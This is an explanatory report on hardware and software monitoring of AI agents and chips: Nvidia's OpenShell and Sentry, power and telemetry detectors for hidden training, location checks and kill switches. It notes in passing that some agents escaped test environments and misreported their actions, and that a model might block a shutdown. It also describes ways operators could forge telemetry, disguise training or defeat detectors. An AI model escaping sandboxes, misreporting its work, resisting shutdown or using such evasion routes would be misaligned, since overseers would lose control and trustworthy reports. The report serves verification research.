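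Nvidia adds classifiers that look for unusual behaviour, which could catch some of the cases that rules miss. But classifiers make mistakes, and an inserted flaw may look like normal code. *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, an article on the German hardware news site Hardwareluxx, leaves open whether Sentry can reliably detect all unwanted activity. *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane*, by analysts at Futurum Group, supports enforcement outside the agent's process but calls for it at every layer where agents operate. It warns that companies will be underprotected if they treat Nvidia's agent toolkit as sufficient governance.

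Even when the rules allow a harmful action, the action is easier to investigate if the record is out of the agent's reach. Nvidia notes that some of the agents that escaped their test environments misreported what they had done. With a record on the card, an investigator can compare the agent's account with the requests it sent.

### One company for the machine and its monitor

Nvidia supplies the processor that runs the agent, the GPUs that run the model and the card that monitors the agent. Hardwareluxx's headline translates as "Nvidia monitors Nvidia". A flaw in technology that these products share could disable the host's protection and the monitor at the same time. Customers may also find it hard to switch to another supplier. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Engineers the Agentic Data Center with DSX Software Control* observes that Nvidia's software would govern storage security, network security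 and the scheduling of computing work, all on Nvidia's hardware.

The objection is weaker because the agents usually come from other companies. Futurum Group reports that coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run unmodified inside OpenShell. Nvidia has no obvious reason to hide these agents' misbehaviour, although it does have a reason to exaggerate how well its products contain them.

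Nvidia can also point out that OpenShell's code is public, so outsiders can look for flaws in it. Controlplane Labs' blog post *Open Source, Closed Rack* replies that Nvidia still decides what goes into OpenShell, and calls on the company to hand it to an independent foundation. Publishing the code also doesn't let outsiders inspect the BlueField chip, on which Sentry's isolation depends.

Adding other companies' security software only partly reduces the dependence. VentureBeat describes systems in which CrowdStrike's controls work inside the OpenShell sandbox and Cisco's work at the edge of the network. If CrowdStrike's software misses an attack, Cisco's may still catch it. But Cisco has also extended its firewall to BlueField cards, so a flaw in the card could affect both the firewall and Sentry.

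A DPU from another manufacturer would give more independence. Marvell's *Agentic AI at Scale* describes a gateway on its OCTEON DPU that decrypts agents' requests to their tools and checks their authorisation. The gateway does part of the proxy's work, but it does not classify behaviour or read host memory. An operator could put such a gateway behind Nvidia's card, so that an agent would have to get past two separately designed devices. The operator would have to buy more equipment and keep two sets of rules consistent.

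The operator owns the card and writes its policy, which is a bigger problem for an outside verifier than the choice of supplier. Attestation could confirm which monitoring software the card had started, but the operator could still approve harmful actions in the policy or run undeclared agents on servers without Sentry. A verifier would need to approve the policy and count the servers independently.

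## Power draw and telemetry as evidence of what chips are doing

A verifier who cannot be sure that every server runs an approved monitor can still measure each server's electricity use. Computation always takes power, and training draws power in a different pattern from inference.

### Why training, inference and idling look different

A chip uses energy each time its transistors switch. An idle GPU switches few of them, so it draws a low, fairly steady current. Inference keeps the arithmetic units busy during prefill but leaves them waiting for memory during much of decode. On a busy server, requests start and finish at irregular times, so the current fluctuates without a regular rhythm.

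Training repeats the same step thousands of times. The model processes a batch of examples in a forward pass, computes the gradients in a backward pass that takes about twice as much arithmetic, and then updates its weights. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) finds that the update stands out most. The paper's explanation is that memory bandwidth limits the update, so the arithmetic units are less active and the current briefly dips.

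When many GPUs train one model, they pause together to exchange gradients. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published measurements in which each cycle of computing and pausing takes about a second and power falls by about 30% during the pause.

### Readings from the chip and readings from outside it

Nvidia's GPUs already measure their own power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and traffic with the host. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of these measurements once a second, with no measurable effect on the GPU's work. They cite another method, based on a detailed profiling tool, that increased running time by 1,200% to 5,300%.

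The prover's software delivers the counter readings, so a prover could invent them or replay old ones from a permitted job while the GPU does something else. Rahman and Tajdari therefore make their results conditional on new hardware protection. The chip would have to guard the counters against tampering and sign each reading, and the verifier would need an attestation of the software that collects the readings.

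A verifier can instead clip a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the magnetic field of a changing current, around the cables that supply the GPU. The prover's software cannot control this probe. But the verifier needs physical access to the machine, a seal that shows tampering, and probably somebody on site.

The prover has reason to worry about the probe too, because researchers have used physical signals of this sort to recover the structure and weights of neural networks. A probe that samples less often might reduce that risk and still be almost as useful to the verifier. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded ten million samples per second, yet their results hardly changed when they kept only one sample in 256.

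### Classifiers that learn to recognise training

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second samples of the current supplied to one H200. The samples covered 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, in both training and inference, and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier first separates AI from other workloads, then training from inference. It was right 97% of the time on models absent from its training data.

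Rahman and Tajdari collected about 117 GPU-hours of telemetry from nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Their classifier distinguished training from all other work with 98.2% accuracy. When they left one type of GPU out of the classifier's training data and tested it on undisguised work from that type, accuracy was above 99% every time. Their evidence that the method works on new hardware is stronger than Gargiulo and Kulp's, but it depends on readings that a dishonest prover could forge today.

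Both teams found that detection falls, in the worst cases below half, for some disguised training that the classifier had not seen before.

False alarms are a problem even with an honest prover. Rahman and Tajdari report a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. If that applied to every 30-second window, a GPU that did nothing but inference would trigger

2,880 × 0.0306 ≈ 88

false alarms a day. A practical monitor therefore has to combine many windows before it calls an inspector.

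### A detector that learns only the permitted work

The prover in an agreement would probably have to declare what each machine does. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) therefore trains a detector only on the declared work. The detector flags anything else, so nobody has to predict how a prover might disguise a training run.

Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling. The detector cuts the recording into five-second windows and describes each one by 25 numbers, such as how its fluctuations divide among frequencies. It then scores each window with an isolation forest, a set of 500 decision trees that split the declared recordings at random. An unusual window takes fewer splits to separate from the rest, so it scores high. Kimpson set the alarm threshold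 so that 5% of the windows in separate recordings of declared work exceeded it.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training hidden in five different ways. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor, with a new window every second and an alarm whenever three of five successive windows were flagged. The test recordings contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden within inference, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor caught all of them, though an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. The median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds. All 188 episodes hid the training in the same way, so the continuous test covers only one of the five methods.

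The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The remaining 28 minutes or so were all decode, with no prefill, and the monitor raised no false alarms in that time. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 false alarms per hour, or about 150 a day on a busy GPU.

Kimpson also trained a version of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on the same GPU. It found all 188 episodes too, but raised three false alarms during the 28 minutes of decode. A classifier trained elsewhere can do much worse. One that Gargiulo and Kulp published labelled all of Kimpson's declared prefill as training, although both studies used an H200.

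| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Chip's own counters, once a second | External probe, 10 million samples a second | External probe, 200,000 samples a second |
| Hardware | Nine GPU types | One H200 | One H200 |
| Learns from | Examples of training, inference and other work | Examples of training, inference and other work | Declared work only |
| Main result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged |
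| Meaning of an alarm | Probably training | Probably training | Work unlike the declaration |

The last row matters to an inspector because Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation.

The experiment was also far from realistic data-centre conditions, with a 168-million-parameter model and a probe monitoring a single GPU. A company that serves dozens of models would have to declare many more workloads, and nobody knows how well the detector would distinguish hidden work from such varied declared workloads. Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who studies it and adapts.

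### Why the reference recording must be complete and honest

Kimpson's detector learns from recordings of declared work, which together form its reference. If inspectors forget to record a permitted workload, the detector will usually treat it as a violation. When the reference contained only decode, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, a failure that inspectors would notice at once.

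Other mistakes produce no alarms. In one test, Kimpson left idling out of the recordings used to define normal activity but included it in those used to set the alarm threshold. Idling then scored as so unusual that the threshold rose above the scores of hidden training, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes. Training during the reference recording can have the same effect, because the detector then classifies it as normal. In either case, the monitor raises no alarms during declared work, just as an effective monitor would.

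The verifier therefore has to watch the recording and make sure only the declared work is running. It should also test the finished monitor on workloads known to be training. This test would expose the mistaken threshold, because the monitor that used it flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. But a monitor with a less serious fault can pass and still miss training that looks more like inference, so the verifier also needs test cases of that type.

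Recording the reference on one day isn't enough. In a small additional check, references based on about four minutes of decode flagged 29% of decode from other days. Kimpson's full reference, which used several days, falsely flagged 0.6% of decode windows on the test day. An agreement would have to allow for repeated visits, at least until somebody measures how a GPU's current changes over months.

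### Evidence at the scale of a data centre

A probe on every GPU would be expensive, so a verifier might prefer a single meter on a building's power supply. The only detection results at that scale appear to be simulated. Power records from real facilities are mostly proprietary, and Kimpson and colleagues had none to test their method on.

In one simulated data centre, a large job takes up 90% of the peak power while several small training jobs run in the background. The verifier has to tell whether the large job is training or inference. A large training run should make power draw rise and fall about once a second, but this rhythm drifts because every step waits for the slowest GPU and hardware slows down when it overheats. A test that looks for one fixed frequency detected 98% of training runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% when the rhythm drifted moderately.

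The team therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score

V = (1/N) × [Σ L<sub>j</sub> − Σ |k<sub>j</sub> − k<sub>j−1</sub>|]

where N is the number of frames, L<sub>j</sub> is how far the chosen frequency stands out in frame j, and k<sub>j</sub> is that frequency's position on a scale with steps of 1/16 hertz. The second sum penalises jumps, so a strong rhythm that drifts slowly scores well and random noise does not. This method caught at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window.

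It needs at least two readings per second, each averaged over half a second or less. Averaging over a time τ multiplies a rhythm of frequency f by

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

If power draw rises and falls once per second, averaging it over half a second preserves 64% of the swing, and averaging it over a full second removes the swing completely. An ordinary meter that reports once a second may therefore fail to detect this pattern even if it measures energy perfectly, so a verifier has to specify the meter before the operator installs it.

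The team also simulated operators who try to hide the rhythm. The most successful method escaped detection in 13% of day-long runs. In a training experiment on a model with 30 million parameters, that method needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. The extra compute needed may be different for a frontier model.

The meter detects a rhythm but not its cause. Large batches of inference can produce a similar rhythm, and an A100's power controller produced one at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second. Batteries that smooth a data centre's load for the electricity grid could also remove the signal. The verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the accelerators, which is easier to arrange while the building is being designed.

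None of this helps to find undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones.

### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

Some agreements would limit the amount of computing, not the type. A power meter seems well suited to this, since every operation takes energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show why it does poorly. They write a chip's power as

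P = r × F + P<sub>0</sub>

where F is the number of operations per second, r the energy per operation, and P<sub>0</sub> everything else, such as idle power and cooling. The meter measures only P. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the voltage, the location of the data and even the values of the numbers.

Suppose a prover declares 100 units of work, each of which could legitimately take between 1.0 and 1.5 units of energy. An energy reading of 150 could mean that each declared unit took 1.5, or that each took 1.0 and the prover also ran 50 hidden units that took 1.0 each.

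Using measurements on A100s, the team calculates that a power reading cannot exclude hidden work equal to as much as 1.16 times the chip's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format. This worst case assumes that every unknown quantity simultaneously takes the value that most helps someone hide work, which may be impossible in practice. But the team also found a schedule that actually hides 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

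If the verifier can rerun the declared work under the same conditions and measure its energy use, fewer honest explanations are possible. Under all the restrictions the team considers, the share of work a prover could hide falls to 5.9%. If the same fraction held for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, a prover could still hide the work of 5,900. A power meter can therefore help check the chip's signed records only for fairly large discrepancies, and only if the verifier also reruns some of the work.

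### Checking where a chip is

A verifier also needs to know that the chips it measures are the only ones in use, and that none has gone to a forbidden country. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a way to check a chip's location without a visit. A trusted server at a known place requests a signed reply from the chip, as in attestation, and measures how long the reply takes.

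No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after t seconds means that the chip is at most

d = v × t / 2

away, where v is the signal's speed and the division by two accounts for the return trip. Light covers about 200,000 km per second in glass fibre and 300,000 km per second in a vacuum. A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km by fibre, or within 1,500 km by any route at all. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Hong Kong could not answer a Singapore server in less than 17 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond reply would rule it out.

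The result is a maximum distance rather than an exact location. Cables rarely run straight, and network equipment and signing add delay, so the limit is larger than the true distance. At the speed of light in fibre, each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit. A slow reply therefore proves very little, since it could come from a distant chip or a nearby one on a poor connection. Servers close to the chips give tighter limits, and using several of them narrows the area further.

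An operator can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive faster than light. The timing check can still fail if the verifier assumes typical internet speeds and the operator has a faster line, or if someone takes control of the server that does the timing. The check also gives no information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. An early version has worked on the H100. In March 2026, a US House committee unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips.

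A signed reply can also expose a fake that might pass a visual inspection, because a replica without the real chip could not produce the signature. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle servers to China. According to the charges, non-working replicas with copied serial-number labels replaced the missing machines during inspections.

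### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and compute audits

Nvidia is developing a location check that measures delays to Nvidia's servers, and Avellar and Grunewald report that it will start with Blackwell chips. The check is part of a wider monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. A program on the customer's machines collects each GPU's power use, temperature, utilisation, errors and software settings and sends this data to a service that Nvidia runs, where the customer can see all its GPUs together.

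Fleet Intelligence began as an optional service for data-centre operators and could not shut a chip down. Specialist cloud providers outside the United States must deploy it under a requirement announced on 30 November 2026. The requirement could let Nvidia monitor many more GPUs than anyone could fit with probes. The service collects data similar to the counters that Rahman and Tajdari used.

Telemetry is much better suited to finding careless providers than dishonest ones, because a provider controls the machines on which the monitoring software runs. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the tamper-resistant counters and attested monitoring firmware needed for trustworthy telemetry do not yet exist. Nvidia also sells chips to the companies it would be monitoring, so a government may want its own access to the data.

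Chinese officials have the opposite concern, that monitoring features could serve as backdoors. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contain any. Software that only sends reports can't disable a GPU, but it lets an American company see how busy a customer's machines are, and a later update could add other functions.

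Audits would take a different approach, by checking how much computing a cloud company has supplied to each customer. In Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, the company goes through its allocation logs, billing records and usage data and calculates

operations = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

For example, 1,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, perform about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 30 days at 40% utilisation. A US executive order, revoked in January 2025, had required developers to report training runs that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about 100 times as many.

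Utilisation is the least certain number. If the company assumes 40% and the true figure is 60%, the real total is 50% higher than its estimate. Telemetry could supply a measured value. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest estimating utilisation from power use, but energy per operation varies so widely that this is unreliable when the customer wants to hide something.

An audit of one company can't catch a customer who splits a large job among several, so the companies would have to share customer information. Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits as moderately effective and the location check as highly effective, though these ratings are their own judgements, not test results. As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly cover renting chips through the cloud, so compulsory audits would need a new law or a condition on each export licence.

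## How hardware and software teams can coordinate

Designers settle most of a chip's features years before it reaches a data centre. A new law requiring audits or signed telemetry can't add a signing key to chips already in use. A developer, however, can change a monitor within weeks. Installing a new linear probe, for example, means loading a very small file. People who build monitors therefore have to tell chip designers what they need long before they know which monitors they will run.

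### When each choice becomes final

A custom chip takes more than three to five years to develop, according to Amber Huffman, a principal engineer at Google Cloud, in Western Digital's *Building the Blueprint for an AI-Optimized Data Center* (2024). OpenAI (2026) reports taking nine months to bring its first chip, an inference accelerator called Jalapeño, from initial design to tape-out, the point at which the finished design goes to the factory. The company believes this is a record for an advanced chip of this kind. The nine months exclude manufacturing, testing and any earlier planning, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Huffman's.

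The table shows where the choices that affect monitoring fall in Jalapeño's schedule. The dates come from OpenAI and from Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). The last column is inferred from where each feature sits in the hardware.

| Stage | Jalapeño's date | What becomes final for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Began by September 2025 | Which data paths a monitor can read; how much memory the chip can address |
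| Tape-out | Nine months after the start | Security processor, permanent start-up code, activity counters, order of addition in the arithmetic units |
| Manufacture and packaging | Samples in the lab by June 2026 | Each chip's secret key; the memory in the package |
| Board and rack design | Not published | Network cards, mirror ports, room for meters and optical splitters |
| First deployment | End of 2026, in limited numbers | Memory and storage in the servers ordered |
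| Wider use | 2027 | Little: firmware, drivers, kernels and probes can still change |

A safety team that asked for new circuits in late 2026 would have been too late for Jalapeño. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was already deep into developing its second chip and was starting to plan a third. The third is probably the earliest chip that such a request could influence from the start.

Other hardware can change sooner. An operator can replace a network card, and a manufacturer can update firmware. Huffman also describes chiplets, separate pieces of silicon that designers combine in one package. A company can make the input and output circuits with an older, proven process and keep the most advanced process for the arithmetic units. If the security processor were on the input and output chiplet, the company might be able to revise that processor without redesigning the arithmetic units,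 though chips already in use would not benefit.

Features that several companies have to agree on take the longest. Huffman estimates that a traditional standard takes two years to define and another two to appear in products. If older chips then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier development, as Petrie and Aarne estimate, a standard begun today would cover nearly all frontier work after 6.7 to 7.9 years.

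### Ho's proposals and what companies have built since

In September 2025, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, called for safety features in the hardware (Gülen, *OpenAI hardware chief calls for kill switches to counter devious AI models*, 2025). Ho said that much of today's safety work is done in software, on the assumption that the hardware is secure and that someone can switch it off. He did not claim that this assumption was already false, but he thought models were devious enough that engineers should make sure it holds.

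The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing* describes his proposals. He wanted kill switches in the system that coordinates a cluster's machines, and telemetry in the chip to detect unusual patterns of computation and memory use. Host processors and accelerators would both have secure enclaves, isolated environments like those used in confidential computing, and trusted execution paths would enforce rules on the model's behaviour at the chip level. He also wanted observability to be a permanent, always-running feature of the hardware, used for more than debugging.

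Secure enclaves are the most developed. Nvidia's H100 already supported confidential computing before the talk, and software companies are now making enclaves easier to use. Red Hat, for example, offers a preview of containers that run inside Nvidia's protected environment.

The kill switches built since then mostly stop single agents. Nvidia's Sentry can cut an agent off from its model, and Nvidia says a new product from the software company ServiceNow lets businesses revoke an agent's access across software and hardware within seconds. Ho worried about a larger problem, that a model that had taken over the software running a cluster might also block the shutdown command. No one seems to have published a test of a hardware switch in that situation.

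Chips already have the counters that Ho's telemetry would need, but they don't yet sign the readings. Enforcing rules inside the accelerator is still a proposal, and flexHEG is the most detailed version.

### What OpenAI and Nvidia's partners contributed

OpenAI was well placed to follow Ho's advice, because he leads its hardware programme. But Jalapeño's design took nine months and had to end before samples reached the lab in June 2026, so work on it had probably begun by the time he spoke.

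In OpenAI's account of the chip, Ho credits close collaboration with the company's researchers and says the team designed the chip around frontier models' demands on memory, networks, kernels and serving software. The account does not mention monitoring, telemetry, security or safety, so it is no evidence that OpenAI built what Ho had asked for. Jalapeño may still have such features, since companies often leave them out of announcements, and TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* notes that OpenAI disclosed more about the design at the Hot Chips conference in 2026.

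According to Converge Digest, Ho spoke in a 2026 talk about designing computation, memory and networks together, and about a new industry agreement, with OpenAI as a founding member, to standardise optical links for AI clusters. Its report of the talk doesn't mention monitoring either, but the agreement could affect monitoring. Optical splitters weaken the signal, so a verifier can safely add them later only if the standard leaves enough margin.

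Nvidia's agent platform has involved more companies. Help Net Security describes it as three layers: the application, which includes the model and its tools; the runtime, which enforces access rules; and the infrastructure, which consists of the hardware and network. Most of the partners' published contributions are in the application and runtime layers.

In Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents service, the program that repeatedly calls the model and chooses the next step runs on one server, while the agent's commands run in sandboxes on another. An agent that broke out of its sandbox would therefore still be on a different machine from the program that directs it. Nvidia says that the service now works with OpenShell and BlueField, so customers can control what an agent reaches through those sandboxes.

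Nvidia reports that engineers at SAP, a maker of business software, are helping to design OpenShell and contributing their work to the open-source project. Salesforce connected OpenShell to its messaging service, Slack, so staff can approve or reject an agent's request for more access.

These partners adapted software to hardware that Nvidia had already designed, and Nvidia doesn't describe any of them as having changed a chip. The partners' work is useful, but it doesn't show how a safety team would influence the next BlueField.

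Monitors can also run on faster hardware of their own. Nvidia said in December 2026 that security companies had run agent-safety models up to 20 times faster on its Groq 3 LPX platform than on existing systems. With a 20-fold speedup, 157 of the half-second checks discussed earlier would add about 4 seconds to a coding task instead of 78.5. This estimate is optimistic because 20 times is Nvidia's best case, and the speedup and the half-second check time come from different tests.

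### A case of joint engineering

Hardware and software engineers worked closely together to speed up confidential computing, which could reduce throughput by more than a third with standard serving software. Nvidia describes three changes to two open-source projects: FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels for language models, and SGLang, a serving engine similar to vLLM.

FlashInfer often has several kernels that can do the same calculation. Its autotuner times them on each matrix shape and picks the fastest. The autotuner normally uses the GPU's event timers, but these are unreliable in confidential mode, so it could pick a slow kernel. It now uses the GPU's global timer register in that mode. To find this fault, someone had to know both that confidential mode disturbs certain timers and that FlashInfer uses them to choose kernels.

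In confidential mode, copying new tokens to the host after every step held up SGLang's scheduler. The copy command has "async" in its name because the program normally continues without waiting, but in confidential mode the command can make it wait. SGLang's developers moved the copying to a separate worker so that the scheduler could continue. They had to learn that encryption changed how the command behaved, while Nvidia's engineers had to learn that copying a few bytes was holding up the whole engine.

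The last change extended SGLang's graph replay, which reruns a recorded group of operations, to prefill and to batches that mix prefill with decode. Replay saves more time than usual in confidential mode because the host sends fewer encrypted commands. Nvidia's engineers knew how much time each command took, and SGLang's developers knew which parts of a changing batch they could record.

A safety team has to hear about speed improvements like these before they go live, because each can affect a monitor. A different kernel may add numbers in a different order, so a verifier who reruns the work needs to know which kernel the autotuner chose. A monitor that copies its scores to the host at every step could bring back the delay that SGLang removed. A probe that runs as ordinary Python code during prefill may stop running once the engine replays a recorded graph instead.

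Nvidia published results only with the changes in place, so the results don't show how much speed each change recovered. Asad and Grunseid's tests suggest that software tuning can remove most of the loss. The team didn't need a new chip, but it did need a clock that still worked in confidential mode. If the chip's designers had blocked that clock too, FlashInfer would have needed a less direct way to compare kernels.

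### Requirements to settle in advance

An AI-written summary on Nvidia's technical blog lists shared responsibility among AI laboratories, businesses and hardware makers as one of the platform's five principles, but it doesn't divide the work among them. The table below combines the evidence on each part of the machine. The owners and deadlines in it are judgements, and no single source sets them out.

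| Requirement | Owner | Deadline | Loss if missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved accelerator memory, from 30 MB for 1,000 small probes to 16 GB for an 8-billion-parameter guard model | Serving team and whoever buys the servers | Before the server order | The monitor displaces users' KV caches or doesn't fit |
| A read-out path that survives graph capture | Serving-engine developers and monitoring team | Before graph replay goes live, and at each engine update | Probes stop without an error message |
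| Deterministic kernels, or a published order of addition | Library makers; chip maker for the arithmetic units | Before the work to be checked begins | The verifier must accept small differences, which can hide data or undeclared work |
| Protected signing keys | Chip designer and manufacturer | Tape-out for the circuit, manufacture for the key | The chip can't produce trustworthy reports and needs replacing |
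| Log bandwidth and storage | Network and storage teams | Before the cluster's network design is final | The operator can keep only text or a small sample of activations |
| A monitor on the data path | Server and rack designers | Before the rack design is final | Some traffic bypasses the monitor, and closing the gap takes new equipment |

Log bandwidth is the easiest requirement to underestimate. In the earlier example of an 80-layer model that processes 10,000 tokens per second, one layer produces 164 MB of activations per second. All 80 layers produce 13 GB per second, about a quarter of the capacity of a 400-gigabit network card. A monitoring team that might want to log every layer for a short investigation could ask for that capacity on a few servers instead of the whole cluster.

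The requirements also differ by user. A developer watching its own models depends mostly on memory, the read-out path and the logs, all of which it controls. An outside verifier depends more on signing keys and documented arithmetic, which only suppliers can provide. If the developer's engineers write the requirements, they may leave out the keys and the documentation.

Chip designers can act on a request more easily if it is written as a test. For example, they can simulate "read one layer's activations under full load and lose less than 1% of throughput" before tape-out, whereas "support safety monitoring" gives them little to test. The 1% target seems realistic, since Wei and colleagues measured a 0.94% loss when they monitored one layer.

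### Tests to rerun after every change

A monitor that worked at launch can fail after an update to a driver, a kernel or the serving engine. Nvidia's confidential-computing benchmark lists the versions of ten components, from the GPU's firmware to the encryption library. Each has its own release schedule, so updates that might break a monitor could come often. OpenAI expects to use chips from Nvidia and AMD alongside its own, so its monitors may have to work on several kinds of hardware.

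Hardware and software teams could share a set of tests and block any update that fails them. The first test would check that the probe runs at all by comparing counters on the host and the GPU with the expected number of calls, as Wei and colleagues did. The teams would then send prompts that should raise an alarm and confirm that the alarm reaches the person on duty.

These prompts need to cover each route through the software. If an update disables the probe only for mixed batches, a thousand prompts sent one at a time will all pass. The tests should include short and long prompts, full and nearly empty servers, text reused from the cache, and graph replay on and off.

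Next, the team would rerun the probe on a fixed set of recorded texts and compare the verdicts text by text, as Khatri recommends. In Khatri's experiments, 0.07% to 0.15% of verdicts changed between configurations when the tokens stayed the same. On 10,000 texts, that would be 7 to 15 changes, so 100 changes after a driver update would be a reason to stop the update. Verdicts from safety probes may change more often than Khatri's did, so each developer would need to measure its own normal range.

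Some CUDA updates change a model's output, so an outside verifier also needs a test that reruns a few stored requests and checks whether the output is still bit-for-bit identical. If it isn't, the prover can record the update and give the verifier a new reference before anyone mistakes the difference for cheating.

For agents, the test should also include an attempt to bypass the monitor. An engineer could start a program on the host that tries to reach the model without passing through the DPU, and the attempt should fail. Engineers should repeat the same test after changing the wiring or network settings.

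A chip maker could run many of these tests before it releases a driver. A public model such as Gemma-2-9B with a simple probe would reveal most faults in the read-out path, so the chip maker wouldn't need access to a developer's secret models or probes. Developers would still have to test their own monitors, but they would receive fewer broken updates.

### Caliptra and shared standards

Suppliers also need a common way to prove what software their machines are running. Caliptra is an open-source design for a root of trust, the part of a chip that its other security checks depend on. It detects tampering by comparing a digital fingerprint of the software with the expected one. The Open Compute Project, in which companies share designs for data-centre hardware, developed Caliptra with another industry group, the CHIPS Alliance.

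Huffman describes Caliptra as the joint work of fierce competitors. Google and Microsoft compete in cloud computing, and AMD and Nvidia in chips. When she spoke in 2024, the project was adding a way to manage the encryption keys of storage drives, so that someone who stole a drive from a data centre couldn't read it. That would also help protect stored logs and KV caches.

Caliptra's design is public, so a verifier can study it without relying on the manufacturer's description, but still can't be sure that a finished chip matches it. Baker and colleagues list checking this as an open research problem, and describe an inspector scanning a chip's layout and comparing it with the published code. They also call for open designs for confidential computing and tamper protection, and for chip makers to adopt these designs in leading AI chips. Caliptra does only part of what they call for.

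The Open Compute Project tries to save time by not requiring complete agreement. Huffman says Google and Meta both use its Open Rack V3 design but share only 90% of it. The two companies kept a few differences, such as the position of the bar that distributes power, because settling them would have taken more time than it was worth.

This approach would suit some parts of monitoring. Companies could agree on the format of alarms and signed reports while keeping their detection methods private. It suits exact re-computation less well, because one missing item can ruin the result. If two companies log the same items except that only one records the batch size, a verifier may be able to reproduce that company's work but not the other's.

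### Obstacles to cooperation

Lost performance is the most obvious obstacle. At $30,000 each, 100,000 GPUs cost $3 billion, so a monitoring feature that takes 1% of their capacity uses about $30 million worth of hardware. Replacing all of them because they lack the feature would cost $3 billion. On this rough comparison, the feature is worth its cost if the chance of having to replace the chips while they are still new is above 1%. Many monitoring features take much less than 1% of capacity, and a protected key doesn't slow the chip's arithmetic.

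The effect of secrecy between companies is harder to measure. Nvidia keeps much of its matrix library and chip design private, and developers have good reason to hide the details of their probes, since attackers could use those details to write prompts that escape detection. Developers that design their own chips remove part of this barrier, and Axios reports that Anthropic is looking into doing so. But they still depend on outside firms. OpenAI did the core design of its Jalapeño chip, while Broadcom contributed specialist knowledge, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). OpenAI also still needs Nvidia and others for training, because Jalapeño isn't designed for it.

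Rivalry may also keep companies away from each other's platforms. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* noted that AMD, Google, Intel, OpenAI and Meta were missing from the launch list in September 2026, and attributed this to competition in chips. By October, Nvidia was listing OpenAI, Google Cloud and Meta among the companies working with its architecture. Rivalry evidently did not keep those three away entirely, though being listed may mean little more than that customers can run their agents in OpenShell.

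Companies can share findings about failures without sharing their designs. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* presents one such scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. It belongs to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations that Nvidia started and the Linux Foundation governs. Through such an exchange, every operator could learn, for example, that a certain driver disables probes. The exchange would depend on companies reporting embarrassing failures.

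Chip makers don't know whether anyone will pay for verification, so they are more likely to build verification features that have another use. Confidential computing protects customers' secrets, telemetry helps operators find faulty machines, and deterministic kernels make software easier to debug. Large buyers can make demand more certain by writing monitoring requirements into their orders. Baker and colleagues suggest that verification could also increase chip sales, because governments that could check how foreign customers use AI chips might replace some export bans with narrower rules. They also propose public research funding and pilot programmes, which would produce tested designs before a treaty or law creates the demand.

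Finally, hardware that lets someone monitor or stop an AI system can also be used against its owner. A kill switch could let a government shut down a rival's data centre, and an intruder might try to trigger it. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without limits could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They would restrict it to very large computing projects, use technology that keeps the data confidential, and require several parties to approve any enforcement. They are especially cautious about mechanisms that both verify and enforce. Ho's proposals combine the two, but a designer can separate them, because a chip can sign its power readings without being able to shut itself down.

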